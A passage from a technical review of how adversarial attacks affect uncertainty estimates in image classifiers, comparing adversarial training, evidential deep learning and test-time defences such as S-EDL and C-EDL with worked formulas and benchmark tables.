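Qin and colleagues did not report calibration under attack. Their network may have learned to be less confident near class borders, but a long enough attack would move the input through that region. In their comparison, Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated training had a calibration error of 7.95% on clean CIFAR-100 images, worse than that of an ordinary network, so the method's name is misleading.

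Recent work on evidential models is still divided, with Barker and colleagues aiming for low adversarial coverage and Sournac and colleagues aiming for stable evidence. A model with perfectly stable evidence would answer as many attacked images as clean ones, so it would appear to fail completely if judged by adversarial coverage.

### Does evidence measure lack of knowledge?

The debate over what should happen to uncertainty under attack assumes that the estimate on the clean input is meaningful, which some theoretical work questions. An ordinary classifier can learn correct probabilities because losses such as cross-entropy are, on average, lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that the losses then in use for training models to predict distributions over probabilities lack this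 property. A model can lower these losses by expressing more or less confidence than the data warrant, and its uncertainty does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

A coin toss makes the problem visible in the 2018 evidential loss. Suppose half of the training tosses are heads and the network outputs parameters (a,a). Its average loss is

1/2 + 1/(4a + 2) + λ(ln a − 1 + 1/a)

where the last term is the penalty on wrong-class evidence. Without it, the loss keeps falling as a grows, so the best output has unlimited evidence. With the full weight of λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a u of 0.89. For λ = 0.1 the best u is 0.36, and for λ = 0.01 it is 0.04. The number of tosses does not appear in the formula, so ten tosses and a million give the same answer. If every toss is heads, the best output has unlimited evidence for heads, even after one toss.

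The 2022 results left open whether a better loss might exist. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved a more general result and concluded that no loss seems to reward faithful epistemic uncertainty the way cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to a broad class of models for classification, regression and count data. They compared the networks' distributions with a reference distribution that evidential methods should estimate, and found that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

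Jürgens and colleagues nevertheless accept the usual defence of evidential models, which is that ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty is enough for tasks such as detecting OOD inputs, resisting attacks and choosing which examples to label next. This is compatible with the coin example, because a real network shares its weights across all inputs and stops training before its evidence becomes infinite, so S can still be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that adding uncertainty about the network's weights would make the estimates more faithful, but this requires more computation.

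The reply supports the ranking only on clean data, and Kopetzki and colleagues found that the ranking collapses under attack. A defence is therefore still worthwhile. It should let an operator keep using the ranking and threshold that worked on clean data, which is a more modest aim than preserving a true measure of ignorance.

Some drift is acceptable for this purpose. Two inputs with S = 12 and S = 4 keep their order as long as an attack changes neither ln S by more than 0.55. For S = 12 and S = 10, the limit is 0.09. A penalty that allows ln S to drift by 0.2 would preserve the order of the first pair but might not preserve that of the second. This may not matter if the operator's threshold is far from both values in the second pair. Multiplying every S by the same factor would leave the ranking intact, but the operator would have to change the threshold.

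A penalty on S or u alone is not enough, because (10,1,1) and (1,10,1) have the same S but favour different classes. The penalty must also keep the evidence with the right class, or the model's confidence will stay stable even when its answer is wrong. The penalty also cannot improve a poor estimate. If a model is confidently wrong about a clean image, preserving that output makes the error harder to correct. Penalties computed only on training images also do not directly protect OOD inputs, where overconfidence attacks do much of their harm.

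## Does ordinary adversarial training already protect uncertainty?

Adversarial training usually defends only the predicted label. If it also protected uncertainty, designers would not need special penalties for the evidence. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), Ledda and colleagues argue that it does protect uncertainty. But in 2026, Sournac and colleagues reported that several methods that made labels more robust were worse at ranking their own errors by uncertainty. Kopetzki and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training had little benefit for Dirichlet models.

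### Why a robust label might bring robust uncertainty

The theoretical argument considers an input x that has label A with probability z and label B otherwise. Given unlimited data, standard training makes the network output z as the probability of A. Now suppose that an attacker can lower the probability of whichever label is correct by β. If q is the network's probability of A on the clean input, the average loss under adversarial training is

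−z ln(q − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − q − β)

and it is lowest at q = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, q is 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54, where the maximum for two classes is 0.69. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training never makes a network more certain about a clean input than standard training does.

An overconfidence attack therefore starts from a higher entropy and must reduce it more to reach a given low value. For underconfidence attacks, the argument is that, with two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so an attack that cannot reach the boundary cannot reach maximum entropy.

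The derivation treats β as fixed, but adversarial training is meant to reduce β, and the extra uncertainty disappears at β = 0. The derivation also requires inputs that occur with both labels, whereas CIFAR-10 gives each image only one. If x always has label A, the loss is −ln(q − β), which is lowest at q = 1, so the network should be fully confident.

The argument about the boundary also does not extend to ten classes. If one class has a probability of 0.30 and the other nine have about 0.078 each, the leading class is well ahead, yet the entropy is 2.15, close to the maximum of 2.30. A tie at 0.5 between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and they offer it as a guide rather than a complete account.

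### Twenty-three robust models under attack

The experiments used fifteen CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist label attacks. All were softmax classifiers, so the uncertainty score was the entropy of the class probabilities.

Ledda and colleagues attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with two attacks of 150 PGD steps each. They reused their 2023 stabilising attack to cause overconfidence, and pushed the output towards equal probabilities for all classes to cause underconfidence. The L-infinity radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They call the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span. The entropy under any other uncertainty attack has to fall within this range, so they treat a small span as protection against all such attacks.

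The mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for 14 of the CIFAR-10 models and from 1.35 to 2.27 for the ImageNet models. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet, so an attacker could on average move the score across 15% to 40% of the possible range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. The remaining CIFAR-10 model had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark this value as unreliable because the model's architecture tends to obscure the gradients that attacks need.

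None of the 23 models was undefended, so these figures do not show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The study bases that comparison on its theory and on the 2023 attacks, in which undefended networks failed completely.

The calibration results support the prediction that robust models are underconfident. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 14 models had average confidence 9 to 39 percentage points below their accuracy. The overconfidence attack made only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models overconfident, but it made four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident, by as much as 28 points. This attack raises a model's confidence in the class it already predicts and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it does not measure how confident the model would be after an attack that changed its answer.

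A model can also have a small span without giving useful uncertainty estimates. For example, a network that gives every class equal probability for every image has a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span was the ResNet-18 whose confidence was 39 points below its accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was only 52.5%. Models that are more accurate under attack do tend to have steadier entropy, but the two are only moderately correlated. The rank correlation between high accuracy under attack and a small span is 0.44 across the 14 models with reliable spans and 0.55 for the ImageNet models.

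### Disguising unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues also mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers and applied the overconfidence attack only to the outliers. The outliers were either MNIST digits or images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes. The table uses the study's model codes and gives AUROC, out of 100, for six WideResNets before and after an attack of radius 8/255.

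| Model | Accuracy under label attack | Mean span | CIFAR-100 classes, clean | Attacked | MNIST, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | 67.7 | 0.35 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 54.1 |
| C6 | 70.7 | 0.37 | 83.6 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| C5 | 67.3 | 0.38 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| C4 | 66.1 | 0.56 | 83.0 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| C9 | 66.6 | 0.56 | 81.8 | 64.2 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| C14 | 63.9 | 0.92 | 84.0 | 34.8 | 94.3 | 91.4 |

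Five of the models still rank attacked CIFAR-100 images better than chance, which undefended networks did not do at this radius in the 2023 experiments. C14 ranks them worse than chance, even though its accuracy under label attack is only about two points below C4's, so robust labels do not guarantee robust uncertainty estimates.

On MNIST, the models with the smallest spans were poor detectors even before the attack. C14 detected attacked digits better than any of the others detected clean ones. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy, which measures ambiguity between known classes, is poorly suited to images far from all of those classes.

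### How can accuracy rise while selective performance falls?

Two hypothetical models classify the same ten attacked images. Model A gets five right, and its five errors are its five most uncertain answers. Model B gets six right, but only three of its four errors are its most uncertain answers, and the fourth is its most confident.

| Share of images answered | Errors accepted by A | Errors accepted by B |
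|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 70% | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 100% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

An operator who answers half the images is better off with A, which makes no accepted errors, but one who has to answer at least 70% should prefer B. AUGRC combines all these operating points and depends on the error rate e and on AUROC:

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term is the AUGRC the model would have with perfect ranking, and the second is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. Multiplied by 100, A's AUGRC is 12.5, all from the first term. B's is 14.0, with 8.0 from the first term and 6.0 from the second. B is therefore a worse selective classifier than A, even though it is more accurate.

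### The benchmark of 2026

Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods as selective classifiers. Four are standard adversarial training (AT) and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The other three are IKL-AT; TRADES-EMFF, which adds evidence-based feature fusion to TRADES; and the evidential method EV-AT, which keeps the log-parameters stable under attack.

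They trained two networks, the large WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each method with three random seeds under each of four data augmentations: basic, Cutout (which masks part of the image), AutoAugment (which learns which image changes to apply) and AugMix. The main test was AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and they also tested in the L2 norm and with PGD.

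The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the large network with basic augmentation. AUGRC and AUROC are multiplied by 100. The last column is the part of the AUGRC under attack that comes from imperfect ranking, calculated with the formula above.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean AUGRC | Attacked accuracy | Attacked AUROC | Attacked AUGRC | Due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.11 | 2.79 | 51.63 | 97.49 | 12.32 | 0.62 |
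| AT-AWP | 85.28 | 2.96 | 53.57 | 96.56 | 11.64 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 3.83 | 52.92 | 93.01 | 12.82 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89 | 3.58 | 55.85 | 93.88 | 11.26 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 3.48 | 56.18 | 93.21 | 11.27 | 1.67 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 3.67 | 50.35 | 93.19 | 14.03 | 1.70 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 2.20 | 55.38 | 96.98 | 10.70 | 0.75 |

TRADES fits the reported pattern because it is more accurate than AT under attack but has a higher AUGRC. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP fit it less well. They have the lowest AUGRC under attack among the six older methods, although Sournac and colleagues describe both as comparatively weak on this measure. Their uncertainty scores rank errors above correct predictions less reliably than AT's do, but the two methods make so many fewer errors that their AUGRC is still lower.

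The methods that rank errors less well all include a term that pulls clean and attacked outputs together. AT and AT-AWP, which are trained only to predict the labels of attacked images, rank errors better. EV-AT also aligns clean and attacked outputs but comes close to AT, perhaps because of its evidential loss. In the ablation, replacing that loss with cross-entropy made the ranking worse.

Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, IKL-AT has an accuracy of 69.90% and an AUGRC of 8.00, compared with 68.05% and 7.85 for AT. Sournac and colleagues cite this as a case where robustness improves but uncertainty estimates get worse. But with the large network, IKL-AT has the lower AUGRC under attack with every augmentation, so its worse average comes entirely from clean images.

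The evidence is clearer for the smaller network. On CIFAR-10, TRADES and IKL-AT both have higher accuracy and higher AUGRC than AT under attack with each of the four augmentations. The next table shows attacked accuracy followed by attacked AUGRC for Cutout.

| Dataset and network | AT | TRADES-AWP | IKL-AT | EV-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large | 52.07 / 12.20 | 56.39 / 11.17 | 55.85 / 12.14 | 56.49 / 10.42 |
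| CIFAR-10, small | 48.35 / 14.12 | 49.97 / 14.57 | 49.53 / 15.53 | 50.20 / 13.66 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 27.45 / 26.79 | 29.86 / 25.96 | 30.92 / 24.73 | 30.69 / 24.51 |
| CIFAR-100, small | 24.06 / 29.41 | 25.40 / 29.01 | 26.44 / 28.05 | 27.09 / 27.21 |

With the small network on CIFAR-10, IKL-AT lowers the penalty for the errors themselves by 0.6 relative to AT but raises the penalty for poor ranking by 2.0. This is the same pattern as in models A and B, but in real data. The conflict is not visible in the CIFAR-100 totals because the gain in accuracy outweighs any loss in ranking.

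### Is EV-AT better?

With the large network on CIFAR-10, EV-AT averages 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52 across the augmentations and across clean and attacked images. The best older method, TRADES-AWP, averages 70.29% and 7.68. Part of this gap comes from unstable training, since TRADES-AWP's accuracy under attack with AugMix varied by three points between seeds. Much of EV-AT's advantage also comes from clean images. With basic augmentation, it is three points more accurate than IKL-AT on clean images but slightly less accurate under attack.

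EV-AT does not lead in every setting. With the large network on CIFAR-100, IKL-AT has a lower (better) AUGRC on attacked images than EV-AT for three of the four augmentations. With the small network on CIFAR-10, plain AT has a lower AUGRC than EV-AT over clean and attacked images with Cutout (8.84 against 8.93) and AutoAugment (8.69 against 8.90).

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT only with IKL-AT in two further settings, and EV-AT did better in both. In the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, EV-AT had an average accuracy of 82.96%, compared with 81.37% for IKL-AT, and a lower AUGRC (2.49 compared with 3.56). On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset of small photographs, EV-AT with Cutout had an AUGRC under attack of 33.23, compared with 33.86 for IKL-AT, a small difference at accuracies below 20%.

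### Does the choice of attack flatter the ranking?

Every method in the first benchmark table has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean images. For AT it rises from 86.8 to 97.5, whereas an attack that damages uncertainty estimates should lower it. AUROC probably rises because the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image when all its attacks fail. The correct answers then come from clean images, on which the model is confident, and only the errors come from perturbed ones.

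PGD with 100 steps, which perturbs every image, gives less favourable results. Averaged over the augmentations, IKL-AT is about four points more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack. With Cutout, however, its AUGRC is 14.06 under PGD and 12.14 under AutoAttack, so its ranking must be considerably worse under PGD.

The PGD results come from a test in which Sournac and colleagues used entropy as the rejection score for all methods:

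| Method | Cutout, clean | Cutout, PGD | AugMix, clean | AugMix, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 3.09 | 15.54 | 3.51 | 15.19 |
| TRADES-AWP | 3.57 | 13.41 | 3.90 | 13.28 |
| IKL-AT | 4.73 | 14.06 | 4.65 | 13.96 |
| EV-AT | 2.85 | 13.14 | 3.00 | 13.16 |

Plain AT now has a much worse attacked AUGRC than IKL-AT, and the two are practically equal over clean and attacked images combined. The claim that IKL-AT is the worse selective classifier on this network therefore depends on using AutoAttack. EV-AT's advantage over TRADES-AWP under attack also shrinks to 0.27 with Cutout and 0.12 with AugMix, where TRADES-AWP's results vary by 1.90 between seeds.

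A difference in scoring also seems to contribute to EV-AT's smaller lead. The older methods' clean values match those in the main benchmark, but EV-AT's clean values rise from 2.64 to 2.85 with Cutout and from 2.78 to 3.00 with AugMix. This suggests that EV-AT's main results used a score other than entropy, although Sournac and colleagues present entropy as the method's rejection score. EV-AT still has the best average over clean and attacked images in this test, but by less than the main results suggest.

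### Dirichlet models trained on attacks

In the 2020 version of their study, Kopetzki and colleagues trained the evidential model and three related models on label attacks, uncertainty attacks or random noise. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16, an older network that lacks the refinements of the RobustBench models.

Training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust, but it did not help any of the four models detect attacked inputs. This is a drawback only for an operator who wants uncertainty to flag attacks rather than stay stable under them.

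Training on label or uncertainty attacks improved robustness for either ID or OOD data, but not for both, as measured by certificates for the trained models rather than by attacks. This is possibly because most of these models are trained only on ID images, and learning to stay confident around those images may also make them confident about OOD ones. These one-sided gains fit the "minor effect" that the 2021 version reports for adversarial training.

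### Which conclusions are compatible?

The disagreement is partly about what counts as protection.

| Study | Models | Aim of the attack | Protection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* | robust softmax classifiers | raise or lower entropy | entropy changes little |
| Sournac and colleagues | robust softmax and evidential classifiers | change the label | errors are more uncertain than correct answers |
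| Kopetzki and colleagues | Dirichlet models | change the label or differential entropy | the score still separates the groups |

A model can meet the condition on entropy but fail the condition on ranking. Suppose the first class is correct and an attack changes the class probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The entropy is 1.03 before and after the attack, and rises only to 1.05 at the tie halfway between. The attack has therefore turned a correct prediction into an error with the same uncertainty score.

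This cannot happen to a very confident prediction. A network's output changes continuously, so to change the label an attack must pass through a tie, where no class has a probability above one half. The entropy there is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If an attacker cannot raise the entropy of an image to 0.69, they cannot change its label. But four of the most robust CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues tested have entropies spread between about 0.6 and 1.8 on clean images. For most of those images, a small span is little evidence of whether an attack can change the label.

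A limited span also lets an attacker swap the order of images with similar entropies, since even the more stable robust models have mean spans above 0.3. This helps explain why Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave little protection against ACE, which is designed to cause such swaps.

The 2024 and 2026 studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find only a weak link between accuracy under attack and the quality of uncertainty estimates among models that are already robust. So although adversarial training can make entropy harder to manipulate than in an undefended network, further gains in robust accuracy need not improve the ranking of errors.

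These studies do not settle whether adversarial training protects the Dirichlet strength S or the uncertainty mass u. The RobustBench models do not output either quantity, and the selective scores in the 2026 benchmark come from label attacks, which do not target S directly. Entropy also does not change when an attack scales all the Dirichlet parameters in proportion. Of the three studies, only the one by Kopetzki and colleagues examined adversarial training with a score that responds to such scaling, and its result was the least encouraging.

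## How does smoothing compare with later defences for evidential models?

S-EDL and conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL) both defend a trained evidential model at prediction time, without retraining it. S-EDL takes the median of an uncertainty score over noisy copies of each input. C-EDL, which Barker and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), runs the model on several versions of each input and lowers the model's evidence when the outputs conflict. In their experiments, C-EDL answered fewer attacked inputs than S-EDL on every pair of datasets, but it also rejected more ordinary inputs.

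### How C-EDL turns disagreement into uncertainty

C-EDL uses transformations that change an image's pixels slightly but should leave its true class intact. The idea is that a model with solid knowledge will give similar evidence for all the transformed views. For each input, the method of Barker and colleagues does the following:

1. Apply T transformations and run the model on each view.
2. Measure how much the Dirichlet parameter of each class varies from view to view (C_intra).
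3. Measure how evenly each view divides its support among competing classes (C_inter).
4. Combine the two measures into a conflict score C.
5. Average the parameters over the views and shrink them all by the factor exp(−δC).

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are:

- C_intra = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ / μₖ
- C_inter = the average over views of 1 − exp(−β Σ q²), summed over all pairs of classes
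- q = 2 · min² / (max · S), for the smaller and larger parameter of a pair
- C = C_intra + C_inter − C_intra · C_inter − λ(C_intra − C_inter)²
- α̃ₖ = ᾱₖ · exp(−δC)

Here μₖ (written ᾱₖ in the last step) and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of class k's parameter over the views. The designer sets β, λ and δ. Every parameter shrinks by the same factor, so the predicted class and the mean probabilities do not change, but u grows by a factor of exp(δC).

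The next table gives three worked examples with three views each, using the illustrative values β = 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

| Parameters in the three views | C_intra | C_inter | C | Final u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,1,1), (10,1,1), (10,1,1) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| (10,1,1), (5,6,1), (2,9,1) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| (5,6,1), (5,6,1), (5,6,1) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Every view in the table has a u of 0.25, so the median u would be 0.25 in all three cases. With a threshold of 0.5, C-EDL rejects the input whose evidence moves from one class to another and accepts the other two.

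In the last case, all the views place the image between the same two classes, yet u nearly doubles. C-EDL thus adds some aleatoric uncertainty to a measure meant for lack of knowledge. C_inter depends only on the ratios between parameters, so a view with no evidence, (1,1,1), gets the same value of 0.74 as one with plenty of evidence divided evenly among the classes, (10,10,10).

C-EDL does not detect an attack that still works after the transformations. If the first class is correct but all three views give (1,10,1), the views have almost no conflict, u is 0.26 and the operator accepts a wrong answer. The noise in S-EDL has the same limitation.

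The median also has an advantage over C-EDL's average. Suppose two views of an OOD image give (1,1,1) and the third gives (1000,1,1). The median u is 1, so S-EDL's rule would reject the image. C-EDL's average gives an S of 336, which the conflict score C of 0.73 reduces only to 78. The final u is therefore 0.04, and the operator accepts the image. This can happen because the evidence in a single view is unbounded, while C cannot grow much beyond 1 and so can shrink S only by a limited factor.

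Shrinking the Dirichlet parameters instead of the evidence can also push the parameters below one, which corresponds to negative evidence and can make u exceed 1. This does not matter for a threshold on u or S, but it can make differential entropy misleading, because that measure is highest when all parameters equal one. Shrinking (1,1,1) to (0.5,0.5,0.5) lowers the entropy from −0.69 to −1.16, so the input looks more certain.

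### Results on six pairs of datasets

Barker and colleagues ran eight methods ten times each on six pairs of datasets. They trained each model on the ID dataset in a pair and took the OOD inputs from the other. The new datasets here are FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), EMNIST (handwritten characters), Oxford Flowers and Deep Weeds (photographs of weeds). The attack was PGD with an L2 limit that varied by dataset.

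The table gives adversarial coverage in percent. EDL++ is C-EDL without the conflict adjustment, so it only averages the parameters over the transformed views.

| Method | MNIST / FashionMNIST | MNIST / KMNIST | MNIST / EMNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Flowers / Weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 61.14 | 23.91 | 15.76 | 15.57 | 12.30 | 8.24 |
| EDL | 52.21 | 20.88 | 7.81 | 20.00 | 14.02 | 13.57 |
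| I-EDL | 47.58 | 19.57 | 6.53 | 19.25 | 14.10 | 12.74 |
| H-EDL | 50.40 | 20.03 | 9.05 | 19.64 | 12.73 | 8.61 |
| R-EDL | 49.05 | 16.40 | 6.40 | 14.61 | 9.40 | 1.25 |
| DA-EDL | 28.74 | 10.06 | 12.30 | 21.48 | 31.88 | 4.69 |
| S-EDL | 48.80 | 14.96 | 6.60 | 3.32 | 7.73 | 11.56 |
| EDL++ | 16.43 | 4.20 | 1.47 | 2.35 | 5.46 | 6.94 |
| C-EDL | 15.51 | 3.01 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 3.17 | 1.93 |

These figures come from the 2025 version of the work. Barker and colleagues repeat the MNIST/FashionMNIST values for EDL and C-EDL in their ICLR slides.

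The benefit of smoothing varies widely across dataset pairs. S-EDL removes 83% of EDL's adversarial coverage on CIFAR-10/SVHN, but less than 7% on MNIST/FashionMNIST. The MNIST/FashionMNIST reduction is 3.4 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 4.1 points if the reported spreads of 9.49 and 8.75 are standard deviations over the ten runs. By the same calculation, smoothing has a clear effect on MNIST/KMNIST and both CIFAR-10 pairs, but not on the other three pairs.

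One possible reason is the ratio between attack radius and noise level. Another is that attacked clothing images may end up in a region of overconfidence too broad for noise to average out. The coverage figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Barker and colleagues conclude that defences applied after training (S-EDL and C-EDL) outperform methods that change the training. This holds for C-EDL in nearly every column, but for S-EDL only on the two CIFAR-10 pairs. On each of the other four pairs, at least one method that changes the training has lower adversarial coverage than S-EDL. On Flowers/Weeds, R-EDL has lower adversarial coverage than C-EDL and answers more ID images (64.78% compared with 47.50%).

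The reduction in adversarial coverage of up to about 90% given in the C-EDL abstract is relative to undefended EDL. The largest reduction, from 20.00% to 1.25%, is on CIFAR-10/SVHN, where smoothing alone achieves most of it. Relative to S-EDL, C-EDL reduces adversarial coverage there by 62%.

### Which images did the attack disguise?

The attacked inputs appear to be OOD images. Barker and colleagues illustrate the attack with a FashionMNIST image that an MNIST model accepts as in-distribution once the perturbation is large enough. EDL's adversarial coverage also rises with the attack radius. If the attacked images were MNIST digits, coverage would start near EDL's ID coverage of 96.61% and have little room to rise.

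An MNIST model should abstain when shown a shoe, since it has no correct class for one. The benchmark does not penalise stable uncertainty, because a model with perfectly stable evidence would accept attacked out-of-distribution (OOD) images exactly as often as clean ones.

Clean OOD coverage provides a useful check on the strength of the attack:

| Pair | EDL, clean OOD | EDL, attacked | S-EDL, clean OOD | S-EDL, attacked | C-EDL, clean OOD | C-EDL, attacked |
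|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 2.52 | 52.21 | 2.41 | 48.80 | 2.00 | 15.51 |
| MNIST / KMNIST | 3.23 | 20.88 | 3.16 | 14.96 | 1.90 | 3.01 |
| MNIST / EMNIST | 10.74 | 7.81 | 10.31 | 6.60 | 8.93 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 10.91 | 20.00 | 10.40 | 3.32 | 4.69 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 17.24 | 14.02 | 17.48 | 7.73 | 9.61 | 3.17 |

On CIFAR-10/SVHN, S-EDL accepts 10.40% of clean house numbers but only 3.32% of attacked ones. If the attack started from house numbers, S-EDL would have accepted more of them without it. C-EDL also accepts fewer attacked images than clean ones on this pair, and even undefended EDL does so on MNIST/EMNIST and CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100.

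An attacker can always leave an image unperturbed, so a worst-case estimate of OOD coverage must be at least as high as clean OOD coverage. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, that means at least 10.40% for S-EDL and 4.69% for C-EDL. C-EDL still does better, but both figures are far above those measured under the attack. An attack computed through the defence might raise them further, which the next section examines.

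### The price in ordinary inputs

C-EDL's lower adversarial coverage comes with lower ID coverage, also in percent:

| Pair | EDL | S-EDL | EDL++ | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 96.61 | 96.06 | 94.93 | 94.18 |
| MNIST / KMNIST | 95.42 | 95.08 | 93.73 | 92.42 |
| MNIST / EMNIST | 92.73 | 92.65 | 90.65 | 89.89 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 67.34 | 65.57 | 60.53 | 54.70 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 63.33 | 63.13 | 59.47 | 53.18 |
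| Flowers / Weeds | 63.67 | 61.70 | 51.73 | 47.50 |

C-EDL loses about two or three points relative to EDL on the MNIST pairs, and between 10 and 16 points on the other three. Barker and colleagues describe the loss as marginal, which is fair only for the MNIST pairs.

On CIFAR-10/SVHN, smoothing lowers adversarial coverage by 16.7 points and ID coverage by 1.8. Moving from S-EDL to C-EDL lowers adversarial coverage by another 2.1 points and ID coverage by another 10.9. If a system received 100 attacked images and 9,900 ordinary ones, C-EDL would reject about two more of the attacked images than S-EDL, but also about 1,080 more of the ordinary ones. C-EDL looks better if the system also receives many unattacked OOD images, because it accepts fewer than half as many of those as S-EDL does.

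C-EDL would have misclassified some of the in-distribution images it rejects. The reported accuracies, 96.07% for S-EDL and 97.98% for C-EDL, seem to count only accepted images. If so, S-EDL gives about 63.0 correct and 2.6 wrong answers per 100 in-distribution images, and C-EDL gives about 53.6 correct and 1.1 wrong. An operator for whom errors are very serious might accept fewer correct answers to get fewer wrong ones.

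### A comparison at equal ID coverage

Any method can reduce its adversarial coverage by using a stricter threshold, so a fair comparison should fix the share of ordinary inputs that each method answers. Each method's threshold also seems to depend on the OOD dataset. EDL answers 96.61%, 95.42% or 92.73% of the same MNIST test digits, depending on which dataset it must reject. An operator rarely knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

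On CIFAR-10/SVHN, S-EDL would match C-EDL's ID coverage if it rejected a random sixth of the inputs it accepts. Its ID coverage would fall from 65.57% to 54.70%, and its adversarial coverage from 3.32% to about 2.8%. A stricter threshold should do better than random rejection, provided that S-EDL's score still ranks attacked images as more uncertain than ordinary ones. At equal ID coverage, C-EDL's advantage in adversarial coverage is therefore at most about 1.5 points.

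The ICLR slides of Barker and colleagues allow a better comparison of C-EDL with undefended EDL because they report the AUROC for separating ID from attacked inputs. On MNIST/FashionMNIST, it is 0.9659 for EDL and 0.9830 for C-EDL. EDL separates the two kinds of input much better than its adversarial coverage of 52.21% suggests, so part of the problem is the threshold.

This AUROC equals the average ID coverage over all possible levels of adversarial coverage, so it limits what a different threshold could achieve. If C-EDL's threshold were relaxed until it answered 96.61% of ordinary digits, as EDL does, its adversarial coverage would be at least 15.5% and at most about 39%, since a higher value would make the average fall below 0.983. Even the upper limit is well under EDL's 52.21%, so C-EDL's gain is real, but it could be much smaller than in the headline comparison. This calculation assumes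 that the AUROC and the coverage figures come from the same score and attack.

### How much does the conflict score add?

Barker and colleagues' ablation suggests that averaging over transformed views produces most of the reduction from EDL to C-EDL, although they call the conflict adjustment highly important. Averaging alone accounts for 94% of the reduction on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 97% on MNIST/FashionMNIST. The conflict adjustment contributes a larger share on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 (21%) and Flowers/Weeds (43%), and ID coverage also drops by several points on both pairs.

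EDL++ is also a form of smoothing, but it takes the mean over transformed images, where S-EDL takes the median over noisy ones. Adversarial coverage on MNIST/FashionMNIST is 16.43% for EDL++ and 48.80% for S-EDL. The choice of copies may therefore matter more than the conflict formula, although the two methods also combine outputs differently. Running S-EDL with the median over the same transformed images would separate the effect of the copies from the effect of how the outputs are combined.

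Barker and colleagues also tried using dropout, instead of transforming the image, to produce the different outputs. Averaging over dropout passes worked badly. On MNIST/KMNIST, it raised adversarial coverage from EDL's 20.88% to 27.79%, and the conflict adjustment then lowered it to 12.40%. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the adjustment reduced adversarial coverage from 15.22% to 9.39% but also reduced ID coverage from 56.65% to 47.04%. So the conflict score is more useful with dropout than with transformed images, but C-EDL with transformed images still has lower adversarial coverage on every pair except Flowers/Weeds.

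### Attack strength and type

Under L2 PGD, EDL's adversarial coverage rises to nearly 70% at a radius of 1.0, while C-EDL's stays below 20%. Coverage is lower on average under FGSM, and C-EDL's remains close to zero. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white without using gradients. The other methods perform poorly against it even when the noise is weak, whereas C-EDL accepts very few of the altered images.

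Barker and colleagues take C-EDL's success against FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise as evidence that it generalises across different kinds of attack. For an operator who faces a determined attacker, this success adds little to the PGD result, because FGSM is a weaker form of PGD and salt-and-pepper noise involves no search for the direction in which evidence grows fastest.

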